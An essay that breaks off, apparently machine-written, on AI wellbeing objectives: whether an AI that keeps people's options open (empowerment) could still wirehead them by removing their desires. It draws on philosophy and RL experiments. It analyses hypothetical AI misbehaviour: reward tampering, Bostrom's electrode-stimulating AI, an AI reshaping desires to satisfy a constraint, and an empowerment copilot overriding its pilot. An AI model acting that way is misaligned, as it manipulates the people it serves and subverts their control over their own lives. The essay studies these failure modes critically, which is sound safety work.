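# Does keeping people's options open prevent wireheading if the desire to use them is removed?

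## How an AI could leave every option open and still remove the wish to use them

A person can keep every option she has and lose the wish to use any of them. In book 9 of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus lands in the country of the Lotus-eaters and sends three men inland to find out who lives there. The inhabitants mean them no harm and give them lotus to taste. Whoever ate it, in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation, "had no longer any wish to bring back word or to return". Homer mentions no guard or locked gate. The men could walk back to the ships, and the crew would gladly take them aboard, but they don't want to go, so Odysseus drags them back weeping and ties them up under the rowing benches. Murray also calls them "forgetful of their homeward way". If that meant they no longer knew the route, the lotus took away an ability as well as a wish. But Odysseus was in charge of navigation, so the men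 only had to return to the ships to get home.

Some AI safety researchers propose that an AI promoting human wellbeing should protect what people are able to do, instead of maximising how happy they feel. One attraction of this idea is that such an AI would not simply drug everybody into bliss. The worry is that it could keep all their options open and still change people's moods or desires until they never used any of them. This is a different problem from that of a person who chooses permanent bliss for herself, understanding what she would lose.

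### Wireheading, and why a happy population is a dangerous thing to ask for

Wireheading means producing the feeling or signal of success directly, in place of the things that normally cause it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the word to experiments James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. AI researchers mostly use the word for a machine that does something similar to itself. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its reward is a number that another piece of software, the reward function, calculates from information about the state of the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains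 that an agent that maximises this number has an incentive to alter the reward function or its output if it can. The paper compares this to hedonic drugs and to the electrodes that doctors have implanted in some patients' brains.

The relevant case here is an AI that stimulates a person's brain. John Danaher (2014), in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a series of examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI with the goal "make us smile" paralyses our faces in a smile. Its programmers add that it must not interfere with the facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They change the goal to "make us happy", and it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres and leaves them running.

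Part of the trouble is defining happiness in code. No programming language has a built-in term for it, and Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that defining it with other human concepts only postpones the difficulty, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Whatever stands in for happiness at that level, such as a smile, a rating or activity in some region of the brain, may be much easier to produce directly than through a good life. Better measurement would not solve this, because if an electrode causes real pleasure, a meter that registers pleasure is accurate, and an AI whose goal was pleasure has achieved it.

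For machines that tamper with their own reward, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends building the agent so that it cannot control its reward signal. The human counterpart would be an AI with no influence over people's moods, which hardly describes an AI that talks to people all day. An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) suggests that having the AI stop at a comfortable amount of happiness may not be a reliable safeguard either. Agents trained on two tasks with a standard reinforcement-learning method received a reward signal that worked like the relief of a need and had a provable upper limit, and they could refill it themselves. They ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy at every setting the experimenters checked, and they did worse than agents with no such signal. A modest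 penalty for refilling brought them back to the task. These were artificial agents serving themselves on two tasks, which is some way from an AI looking after people.

### Why "keep people's options open" looks like a safeguard

The argument for preserving people's options is that an AI may not know what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, note that an assistant has trouble inferring a person's goal when there are many possible goals or when the possibilities are unknown. They propose that it instead increase her control over her surroundings, which preserves her ability to reach whatever state she eventually aims for. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that an AI can do real damage by strongly pursuing a slightly wrong idea of what a person wants, and proposes an assistant that enables her to bring about a wide range of future states. Both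 papers build on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions could influence the future.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) go furthest in this direction in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They argue that human goals change and can't be determined exactly by observation, so their AI neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals. Instead, it tries to keep a broad set of goals that people might have within reach. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), calls the ability to pursue diverse goals essential for wellbeing. It cautiously suggests that an AI that promotes this ability, without pushing the measure to its maximum, may be safer than one that maximises people's utility directly. Jacob Cannell makes the popular version of the case in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that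 whatever people value today, they would probably like more options later.

Keeping people's options open protects them from wireheading by electrode. Someone kept in permanent bliss who can no longer get out of bed, hold a conversation or remember where she lives has lost nearly all her options, and any sensible measure of them will fall. The safeguard is weaker against a subtler change that leaves people's options intact but removes their wish to use them. Its appeal is that the AI never asks what people want, and so avoids getting it wrong, but this also gives the AI no direct reason to notice that they have stopped wanting things.

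An AI whose only aim was to protect people's options might have no motive to change their desires. But a designer may well make protecting options a side condition on some other aim. Heitzig and Potham mention, but do not pursue, a use of their measure in which an AI could optimise another quantity on condition that long-term human power never drops below its starting level. If that quantity is happiness, the AI will look for the easiest way to make people happy without reducing their options, and a change of mood or desire that closes no options is an obvious candidate. The change need not be deliberate. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that an AI whose reward matches a person's true utility can still, through its recommendations, shift her preferences and weaken her control over her later choices.

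### Option, capability, functioning, motive

An option is open to a person if she would succeed in it if she tried, whether or not she wants to. *The Capability Approach* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses voting as an example. A woman may have the legal right to vote but be unable to, because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Another may live next to the polling station, but in a country that bars women from voting or where she risks a beating if she turns up. Neither has the option open to her. A third woman can get there safely and vote, but stays at home because she prefers to. The option is open to her even if she never votes.

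The entry describes an approach to wellbeing that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. In this approach, a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or seeing friends. It need not be strenuous, and Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, counts lying peacefully in the grass as one. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. The Stanford entry defines capabilities as what people can do and be "if they so choose", wording that Ingrid Robeyns and Morten Fibieger Byskov kept when they revised the entry in 2025. The wish to do something therefore enters the definition only as a condition. Whether a person has the capability to sail home depends on what would happen if she chose to sail, not on whether she ever will or what became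 of her wish to.

Sen's best-known illustration, which he used in *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures, shows why one would want to look beyond functionings. Two people are starving and equally undernourished, one because she is very poor and has no alternative, the other because he is religious and is fasting. A record of their nourishment alone would show no difference between them, yet only the man who is fasting could eat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, a sound evaluation should therefore take account of both what people achieve and their freedom to achieve it.

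Consider a third person, who does not appear in Sen. She has food and no faith that forbids eating it, but she doesn't eat because somebody has taken away her appetite. She would succeed in eating if she tried, so the definitions above group her with the man who fasts. Sen also proposes "refining" a functioning to include freedom in the description of what someone does, so that choosing A when B is available is a different functioning from choosing A when B is not. This also groups her with the man who fasts, since both have food available, unless one denies that she is choosing at all. The difference is that he goes without food because of his own conviction, while she does so because somebody else removed her appetite.

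She has lost motive, the desire, interest or drive that leads a person to take up an option. Sen's contrast works well for telling poverty from abstinence, where motive can be ignored because nobody has interfered with it. He also considers a case close to the reverse of hers. Someone chooses style of life A from four options, A, B, C and D, and then B, C and D become unavailable. Sen thinks it is not absurd to say that the person's standard of living has fallen a little, though their life goes on as before. The Lotus-eaters instead left B, C and D available and removed the interest in them.

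### Ana's evenings

A small example helps distinguish the possibilities. Ana can spend an evening in four ways: seeing friends, repairing her boat, studying, or staying in her chair. Each choice leads with certainty to its own outcome, so if she sets out to see friends, she sees them, and if she works on the boat, the repair gets done. Until now she has chosen each of the four equally often. Staying in the chair is a perfectly good functioning, as Nussbaum's remark about the grass allows, and nothing is wrong with Ana spending a quarter of her evenings there.

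An AI tasked with improving Ana's life then intervenes in one of three ways. All three raise her mood by the same amount and leave all her options open, meaning that she would still succeed at any of the four things if she tried. The percentages in the table are invented, and only their pattern matters.

| | Friends | Boat | Study | Chair | What Ana wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | all four, at different times |
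| Goal removal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | the chair |
| Loss of drive | 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% | all four, as before |
| Comparison case | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | all four, as before |

In goal removal, she stops wanting the other three, much as the men who ate the lotus in the Odyssey stopped wanting to go home. If you asked her whether she missed the boat, she would truthfully say no. She keeps her skill, and if the wish came back for one evening, she would work as well as ever.

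A person who loses drive still has all her wishes. At six o'clock Ana wants to see her friends, and at eleven she is still in her chair, though she meant to go and nothing stood in her way. On the rare evenings when she does get started, because a friend comes to the door and takes her along, the outing succeeds like any other. People can fairly dispute whether the boat is open to someone who cannot bring herself to begin. Under the definition of an open option, it is open because she would succeed if she tried. The Stanford entry uses "if she chose" instead, and one may think that trying does not belong in the condition.

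In the comparison case, Ana feels better and still spends a quarter of her evenings on each option. Whether moods can be lifted like this is a question for brain research on pleasure and motive. If they can, an AI that lifted Ana's mood would have done her a favour, and a rule that AIs must never affect anyone's mood would forbid that favour too.

An AI that aims at happiness has no reason to prefer any of the three interventions, since they all raise Ana's mood equally. An AI that only counts open options has no reason to either, since she has four in every case. A record of how she spends her evenings would differ after goal removal and loss of drive, but it would look much the same if Ana had grown tired of boats and company on her own. An AI that treated every such change as damage would keep urging her to go out. The question is which target would let the AI tell goal removal and loss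 of drive from the comparison case, and from each other, while leaving Ana free to change her mind.

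## The view that open options are enough

One answer is that the AI doesn't need to tell these cases apart, because it owes Ana only a choice of four evenings, and whether she wants them is her own business. There is a serious argument for this view, starting from the example of a slave, though the view sounds careless about Ana.

### Why a slave can't free himself by wanting less

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford, treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires. When he reprinted the lecture in *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he withdrew this definition in a new introduction. If a man is free as long as nothing stops him getting what he wants, then somebody can free a slave either by unlocking the door or by getting him to stop wanting to go out. A slave who wanted only what his master allowed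 would be as free as anyone. Berlin thought that any definition with this consequence had to be wrong. He also saw that, under this definition, a tyrant could "free" his subjects by conditioning them out of whatever desires he had decided not to satisfy.

Berlin therefore measures a person's freedom by how many doors are open to them, how wide the doors stand and what lies behind them. Whether the person walks through any of them makes no difference, so someone who would rather sit still and vegetate is no less free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* defines negative liberty, the kind Berlin is measuring, by the actions available to a person. It contrasts this with positive liberty, which means taking control of one's life and realising one's fundamental purposes.

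An AI told to satisfy people's desires can either give them what they want or condition them to want what they already have, and conditioning may well be easier. An AI told to keep people's options open gains nothing by conditioning them. This is the best reason to leave desires out of the target, because any target that includes them gives the AI a reason to change them. Leaving them out also protects people who are content with little. A target that penalised unused options would count against Sen's fasting man, who could eat but chooses not to.

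But if losing a desire can't make the slave any freer, it can't make Ana any less free either. Berlin separated freedom from desire so that a master couldn't claim to have made his slaves freer by conditioning them. With the two separated, nobody can object on grounds of freedom to conditioning that leaves every option open.

Berlin himself didn't completely cut the link between freedom and desire. A footnote to the 1958 lecture lists what the extent of a person's freedom depends on, including how important the various possibilities are in his plan of life, given his character and circumstances. By this measure, the AI may have made Ana less free, since after goal removal her boat has no place in her plan of life. But by the same measure, a tyrant who conditions his slaves until the world outside has no place in their plans makes them freer, because the locked door matters less. Keeping the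 slave argument requires weighting options by something the master can't change, such as the plans people had before he conditioned them. That would be a rule about how desires change, which counting options doesn't provide.

### Why an unused option might be worth having

Berlin's argument explains why desires are the wrong thing to measure, but not why an option that nobody uses is worth anything. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with a philosophy journal, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) recalls that when he was ten, his father took him to see the border between West and East Germany. There was a stretch of grass, then a fence with towers, and his father told him that if he walked across the grass, a soldier would shout "Halt!" and then shoot. His father also enjoyed an East German dictionary that defined freedom as the recognition of necessity. By that definition,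 the people behind the fence could become free by accepting it.

Carter separates two kinds of value that a freedom can have. The freedom to practise a religion has specific value if practising it is valuable. It also has non-specific value, which is the value it has simply as freedom, whatever it is a freedom to do. Carter argues that when people call one society freer than another, or demand more freedom or equal freedom, their claims only make sense if the amount of freedom matters in itself. That amount must then be measured without asking how good the options are, because a measure that gave extra weight to good options would only be measuring their goodness. Likewise, whether Ana is free to repair her boat doesn't depend on whether repairing it would do her any good. Carter defended the underlying claim earlier, in *The independent value of freedom* (*Ethics*, 1995).

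Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* collects the reasons liberals give for thinking that freedom has this kind of value. They argue that the state may be wrong about what is good, that people learn from each other's experiments in living, that acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life, and that it is illegitimate to force people for reasons they reasonably reject. Garnett describes the first reason as a kind of insurance. Even if someone is sure that her blue car is the best way to travel, it is still worth having an alternative in case she is mistaken. All four reasons apply easily to an AI in place of the state.

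But insurance is worth having only if the holder can make a claim. Suppose the chair turns out to be a poor way to spend a life. Before the AI intervened, Ana would have found this out by getting restless. After goal removal she doesn't get restless, so the three other evenings insure her against a mistake she can't notice. After loss of drive she notices the mistake but still doesn't go. The argument from experiments has a similar weakness, because other people learn nothing from an experiment that Ana is free to run but never runs. The argument from judgement is harder to assess, because if the AI removed her old judgements, one can say either that she is acting freely on her new ones or that the new ones aren't hers. This suggests that most of the reasons for valuing unused options are reasons for wanting people to be able to use them later, and that these reasons weaken when an AI has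 made sure nobody will.

*The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects Carter's thesis outright. It proposes instead that people need freedom to perform valuable actions, but that freedom adds no value of its own. If that is right, three evenings that Ana will never take up enable nothing, and an AI that preserved them has preserved very little. If Carter is right, the AI has preserved something that matters. But Carter holds that freedom as such and the particular things people do with it both have value. Even if he is right, his argument shows only that open options belong in the target, not that they are enough.

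Carter's later idea of opacity respect looks more like a reason against changing Ana's motives than a reason not to count the change. The idea is, roughly, that treating people as equals means declining to look inside them and grade their powers of judgement. An AI that tracked Ana's motives to decide whether they were healthy would be doing just that, which is a real drawback of any target that includes motive. But opacity respect is an odd defence of this AI, which has already reached inside Ana and changed her motives.

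### Three conditions that force counting

In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for ranking sets of options by the freedom of choice they give.

1. If two people have one option each, they have equal freedom, whatever the options are. Ana confined to her chair has as much freedom of choice as Ana confined to her boat, which is to say none.
2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone. {friends, boat} beats {friends}.
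3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. If A gives at least as much freedom as B, and x is in neither, then A with x gives at least as much as B with x, and the other way round.

Suppose also that the ranking is transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking that meets all these conditions is the one based on the number of options.

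Ana's evenings can illustrate the proof, which is short. By the first condition, {friends} and {boat} tie. Adding study to both gives a tie between {friends, study} and {boat, study}, by the third condition. Likewise, {study} ties with {chair}, and adding the boat to both gives a tie between {boat, study} and {boat, chair}. By transitivity, {friends, study} ties with {boat, chair}, although the two sets have nothing in common. The same steps show that any two sets of equal size tie. For sets of different sizes, {friends, boat} beats {friends} by the second condition. Adding study to both shows that a set of three beats a set of two, and repeating the step shows that a set of four beats a set of three, and so on.

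None of the conditions depends on what anybody wants, so the ranking doesn't either. Sen objected in the same year. If freedom is measured by counting options, a person with three options she regards as bad, awful and gloomy has exactly as much freedom as a person with three she regards as good, excellent and superb. Sen thought this absurd and concluded that a ranking of freedom has to take some account of people's preferences. He has a point about the two lists, and Garnett places him among several writers who hold that a measure needs some sensitivity to the value of particular options to avoid counterintuitive results.

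The value of Ana's options, though, depends on which preferences one uses to rate them. The standard approach in economics values a set of options by how highly the person rates the best one. After goal removal, Ana thinks the chair is superb. If she used to rate each of her four evenings as merely good, the AI has improved her set by making her want less, as in Berlin's example of the slave. Sen didn't propose measuring freedom by the best option alone, but any measure that relies on Ana's current ratings gives the AI some reason to change them. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested using the preferences that a reasonable person might have, which an AI can't alter by working on Ana alone.

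Another difficulty with counting options affects even the protection that the view is supposed to give. Pattanaik and Xu themselves noticed that a blue car and a train seem to offer more choice than a blue car and a red car, though each set has two members. Garnett gives a more extreme example, comparing a fridge with fifty identical cans of Coke to one with five hundred. Suppose an AI sells Ana's boat and puts three more armchairs in her living room. By a simple count, she has lost one option and gained three, going from four to six.

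A better way of counting might fix this. Carter proposes measuring how much physical change a person could make in her surroundings. As Garnett explains, a new option that closely resembles an old one will then usually add little, so the armchairs wouldn't make up for the boat. The economist Robert Sugden objects that every method of dividing actions into units already takes some view of what matters. Carter replies that this may be true but does less damage than Sugden thinks, because one can have ethical reasons for choosing a unit, such as physical change, as long as the measure itself contains no ethical terms. Garnett defends a middle course, a measure that combines a pure count with some weight for specially valuable options. None of these views requires considering what Ana feels like doing.

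### The same count in bits

AI researchers came to a similar measure for a different reason. Designers of artificial agents normally have to invent a goal for each new task and then adjust it until it works. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a more general alternative called empowerment, which they define as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel.

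A channel, in information theory, is anything that carries signals from a sender to a receiver, such as a telephone line. Its capacity is the largest amount of information it can carry each time it is used. For empowerment the sender's signals are a person's actions, A, and the receiver's end is the state of the world afterwards, S′. The amount of information passing from one to the other is their mutual information:

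I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning what the person did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much learning the action reduces the observer's uncertainty.

Two things determine this quantity. One is how the world responds, meaning the probability of each outcome given each action. The other is how often the person takes each action. Empowerment keeps the first and discards the second, by taking the maximum over all ways of acting:

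empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. The maximum covers every pattern of behaviour open to her, including those she would never adopt.

Suppose she has k options and each leads with certainty to its own outcome. The action then determines the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′). Because each outcome comes from exactly one action, H(S′) equals the uncertainty about which action she took. That uncertainty is greatest when all k actions are equally likely, and its maximum, log₂ k bits, is her empowerment. One option gives 0 bits, two give 1, three give about 1.58 and four give 2. Since log₂ k rises with k, empowerment ranks sets of options in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's count.

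Empowerment therefore has the same peculiarities as the count. Sen's bad, awful and gloomy options score 1.58 bits, the same as the good, excellent and superb ones. Ana's house without the boat but with three extra armchairs scores log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, as long as the description of the world records which chair she is sitting in. The choice of description matters in other ways too. Klyubin and colleagues' early formulation measured how much the agent could influence its own future sensor readings. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that an agent could then score well by standing in front of a mirror, which shows it a distinct image for every movement, and that using states of the world instead largely avoids this.

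Empowerment improves on counting when options are unreliable. Suppose the bus to Ana's friends fails to come half the time, and on those evenings she ends up in her chair. A plain count treats seeing friends as either open or closed. Empowerment gives a value in between, about 1.70 bits, equivalent to three and a quarter fully reliable options. This fits Berlin's remark that it matters how wide a door stands.

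### Ana's two bits

Ana began with four options whose outcomes were certain, which gives 2 bits. The three interventions can change only how often she takes each option, which is her own p(a). The figure is a maximum over all possible p(a), so it doesn't depend on hers and is still 2 bits after goal removal, after loss of drive and in the comparison case.

An AI that lifted her mood by locking the front door and hiding her books would get a different result. If she had only the chair and the boat left, she would be down to 1 bit, and if she had only the chair, she would have none. The measure is useful here because bliss isn't in the formula, so no amount of it can make up for the lost bits.

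The score for loss of drive is open to some argument. The calculation takes her attempts as the sender's signals, and her attempts succeed. If the channel started earlier, with what she means to do at six o'clock, her failure to begin would have the same effect as the unreliable bus, only much worse, and the score would fall. The mathematics and Klyubin and colleagues' definition both allow this. But counting an intention as an input is a view about what a person is able to do, not a result of information theory. It also wouldn't help with goal removal, because there she carries out her intentions without trouble on every evening that she has them.

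An empowerment score depends little on whether anyone has a motive. In the comments on his *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell notes that one can compute empowerment for an output channel that no agent controls, and the result is the same as if an agent did control it. For example, a dial with four settings, each of which turns on a different light, scores 2 bits even in an empty house.

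### Cannell's argument that an AI need only empower us

Cannell knows that the measure ignores what people want and thinks this is its great advantage. He argues that whatever someone's final goals are, the early steps towards them are much the same: stay alive, learn, get richer and keep in good standing with others. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence and usually mention it as a danger, since it suggests that an AI with almost any goal would seek power for itself. Cannell uses it to argue that an AI can help us without learning our goals in detail. If pursuing nearly any goal involves gaining power, the AI "simply needs to empower us."

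In the comments, Cannell gives the claim a rough mathematical form. Let w_t be the state of the world at time t, V a person's true values, which the AI doesn't know, and P a measure of her power. Let β be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she cares about the future. When β is near 1, next century counts nearly as much as next week. The AI could choose a plan to maximise Σ βᵗV(w_t), which is what she wants, or one to maximise Σ βᵗP(w_t). He claims that, for a wide class of values, the two plans become the same as β approaches 1.

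He adds a reason for preferring P even if one knew quite a lot about V. Human values drift, so errors in modelling them grow with time. A well-calibrated forecast of what people will want in the distant future must therefore be spread widely over many possibilities, and he thinks maximising empowerment amounts to planning for that forecast.

The early experiments he describes are small. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. When each action has only one possible result, this is equivalent to increasing the leader's empowerment and is easier to compute. The assistant opened a door for the leader without any information about the leader's goal. In a game of tag, where assistants had to keep the leader from being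 caught, agents trained to preserve the leader's choices did better than agents trained directly on the task. A less encouraging result came when the leader's reward lay at the end of a tunnel, where she had few places to go. An assistant that planned far enough ahead got out of the way, but one with a short planning horizon blocked the entrance, which kept the leader where she had more options.

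A commenter on Cannell's post pointed to the same problem in an experiment by Du and colleagues, who gave human players an AI copilot for a video game about landing a spacecraft on the moon. They trained the copilot partly on the game's score and partly on an approximation of the pilot's empowerment, because the exact quantity is too hard to compute in real time. With a moderate weight on empowerment, the copilot made the craft steadier and helped people land. With too much weight, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in mid-air can go in many directions while a craft on the ground can barely move.

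The commenter argued that people often want to give up options. Tourists shut themselves in a submarine, and protesters have themselves tied to trees. Cannell answered that the landing game is too short to show anything. If the lander had limited fuel and its pilot had years of her mission left, hovering would end in a crash, and landing safely would give her the most power. This seems right about landers but is less convincing about giving up options in general, because some of what people care about requires it and doesn't lead to more power later.

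Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that wants him to be powerful would want him to hoard his power. It doesn't care what he would use the power for, and it is even against his using it, because then he would have less. He compared human values to rivers that start in different places. A process that pushes everyone towards wanting power carries them all to the same ocean, and someone who has reached it has forgotten where he started. He wrote that such an AI would really like to persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake.

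Cannell conceded part of this. He agreed that empowerment favours saving over spending, and said this is why his title includes the word "almost". He suggested using a model of people's actual values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, or setting the AI's β to match people's actual patience. He also thinks that many cases of spending convert one kind of power into another. Someone who pays for an evening out with friends, for example, turns money into standing and friendship.

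He gave several answers to the worry about rewriting people. One is that an AI cleverer than we are can make us rich more quickly by doing the work itself than by brainwashing us into working harder. Another is that an AI maximising someone's power has no incentive to change her long-term goals, though it might try to make her more patient. He also argues that the AI has to preserve her identity for "her" power to mean anything, and that real empowerment would include power over the AI itself. Steiner replied that identity is then only a constraint, and that the AI would look for the most powerful being that still passes for him by whatever test the AI uses.

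Cannell is right that an AI maximising Ana's power gains nothing by altering her long-term goals, since her power doesn't depend on what she wants. But altering them wouldn't reduce her power either, so the measure wouldn't deter an AI from doing so if it was also trying to make her happy.

Cannell's argument from drifting values has a similar gap. Planning for a wide range of future goals makes sense when nobody knows what Ana will want in twenty years. After goal removal, though, the AI knows she will want the chair, because it brought this about. If it still scores her as though she might want anything, it assumes an uncertainty that it has itself removed.

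One of Cannell's own examples suggests that he wouldn't accept this result. When a commenter called JenniferRM asked what an empowering AI would do about someone who no longer wanted to live, Cannell imagined Bob, a happy man until a cosmic ray strikes his brain and causes a tumour that makes him suicidal. Cannell argues that Bob before the accident would have wanted somebody to prevent this, and that the earlier Bob's wishes should prevail. But this argument depends on what Bob wanted before something interfered with his brain, and by the same standard, removing Ana's goals would be wrong. Channel capacity doesn't take those earlier wishes into account, so by that measure Bob's tumour is bad only because he would die.

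### Actions nobody could find, and actions nobody could want

Cannell raises one difficulty with channel capacity himself. Anyone could type a fairly short string of characters today that would give her control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By the raw measure that money is practically hers, since typing the right string is one of the things she could do, but in reality she has no hope of finding it. Cannell concludes that a good measure should consider only "likely/possible" states, and should treat a person's future actions as the product of a physical mind with limited computing power.

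Another commenter illustrates the same difficulty with an AI that sits someone down in front of a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every keystroke leads to a different universe, so her capacity is enormous, but she can't steer because she can't tell which keystroke leads where. The box would add very little to her score on a measure that accounted for what she is able to work out.

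The raw measure counts every action whatever the motive, including actions that nobody could want. Cannell's phrase covers two different corrections that might remove such actions. If the measure drops what is impossible for Ana, it excludes typing the string of characters but still counts repairing the boat, because she knows how to do that. If it drops what is unlikely, it also excludes repairing the boat after goal removal, since there is then no chance that she will touch it. An accurate physical model of her brain doesn't settle which correction to use, because it would predict equally reliably that she won't type the string and that she won't repair the boat.

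The usual way to tell the two cases apart is to ask what would happen if Ana wanted to act. Wanting the money wouldn't help her find the string, but if she wanted to repair the boat, she would. This test brings back the definition of an open option under which Ana has lost nothing. Refusing to count unlikely options as open creates a different problem, because a man fasting on principle is as unlikely to eat as a man with no food. Loss of drive is an intermediate case. Ana wants to go out but doesn't manage it, which is a little like wanting the money and not finding the string, so a defender of open options could count it as an inability without giving up very much. The defender can't extend this to goal removal, which takes away the desire itself.

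### Options that decay when nobody uses them

The best remaining defence is that people lose options they don't maintain. If Ana never leaves her chair, the boat rots, her friends stop calling and she forgets what she studied. If she loses one option in each of the first three years, her score falls from 2 bits to 1.58, then to 1, then to 0. An AI that planned only for tomorrow evening would miss this, but Cannell's AI would take it into account because it adds up people's power over a long future. So would an AI that pursued happiness on condition that nobody's options ever fell below their starting level. Either AI would have a reason to keep Ana using her options, and so perhaps a reason not to remove her wish to use them.

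This safeguard would probably rule out the crudest kinds of sedation. It also gives some protection against someone slowly and contentedly giving up one thing after another until there is nothing left to go back to. But the AI only has to keep the options open, and it can do that without Ana using them. It could varnish the boat every spring, stay in touch with her friends on her behalf and give her a refresher course now and then. If that were easier than restoring her interest, or made her happier, an AI with this target would prefer it, and Ana would still have her 2 bits after forty years in the chair.

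## The view that nothing is lost if the person is content

Someone might fairly ask why the AI should keep varnishing Ana's boat. She is happy in her chair and has no wish to see the boat again, so she will never notice any benefit from keeping it seaworthy. Two old theories of wellbeing support this objection. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On either theory, an option matters only for the pleasure or satisfied desire it brings. If Ana has stopped wanting three of her four evenings, she has lost nothing, and she would lose nothing if somebody closed them off.

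### What a hedonist sees in Ana's chair

Roger Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for any being, and that it is good only because it is pleasant. Hedonists can still value money, friendship or a nice house, as the textbook *The Philosophy of Well-Being* points out, but only as means to pleasure. Ana's boat was good for her as a means to pleasure while she enjoyed working on it. After goal removal, she gets no pleasure from the boat and plenty from the chair.

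In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Ben Bramble bases hedonism on what he calls the experience requirement, under which something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's experience is like. Suppose the AI sells the boat and Ana, who no longer goes to the boatyard, never finds out. Her evenings feel exactly as they would have if the AI had kept it, so by this requirement the sale hasn't harmed her.

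Critics answer with cases of undetected deception. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one from Shelly Kagan. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another man's life feels exactly the same, but everyone around him is deceiving him for personal gain. Most readers think the deceived man's life is worse, although he will never feel the difference.

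*A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) defends a pleasure-based theory on which things other than a person's feelings can be good or bad for her. Anything she takes pleasure in is good for her, and anything she takes displeasure in is bad for her. Ana took pleasure in the boat before the AI intervened, so the boat itself was good for her. Afterwards she takes pleasure only in the chair, and the rotting boat doesn't displease her, so it is neither good nor bad for her. On this theory, she could object to goal removal only if she minded it.

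The hedonist's verdict on loss of drive is harder to accept. Ana wanted to see her friends, but at eleven o'clock she is still in her chair. A hedonist can doubt that she would be as cheerful as the example supposes, since frustration usually hurts. But if she is, he has to say that she is no worse off for missing them.

### Why people refuse the experience machine

Robert Nozick made the best-known objection to hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 84% of participants refused in a study by Dan Weijers and 71% in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. For decades philosophers took such refusals to show that contact with reality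 is good for people in its own right.

Later studies suggest that part of the refusal is a preference for whatever life one already has. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% preferred to stay if the alternative was a maximum-security prison, and 50% if it was life as a millionaire in Monaco. Weijers (2014) tried to remove this bias with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 82 people, 54.5% thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Weijers concluded that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

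Rowland replied that Weijers's version offered far more pleasure inside the machine than outside. When he made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. He thinks many people believe pleasure is the most important good but not the only one. The encyclopedia objects that participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference.

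Ana's situation is closer to an experiment by Hindriks and Douven than to the tank. They replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. But when Inglis asked whether we should want a future in which machines give every sentient being constant, heroin-like pleasure, only 5.3% said yes. The people in both studies still had their own desires when they answered, and nobody asked them about an AI that first changes what they want.

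### Desires that Ana no longer has

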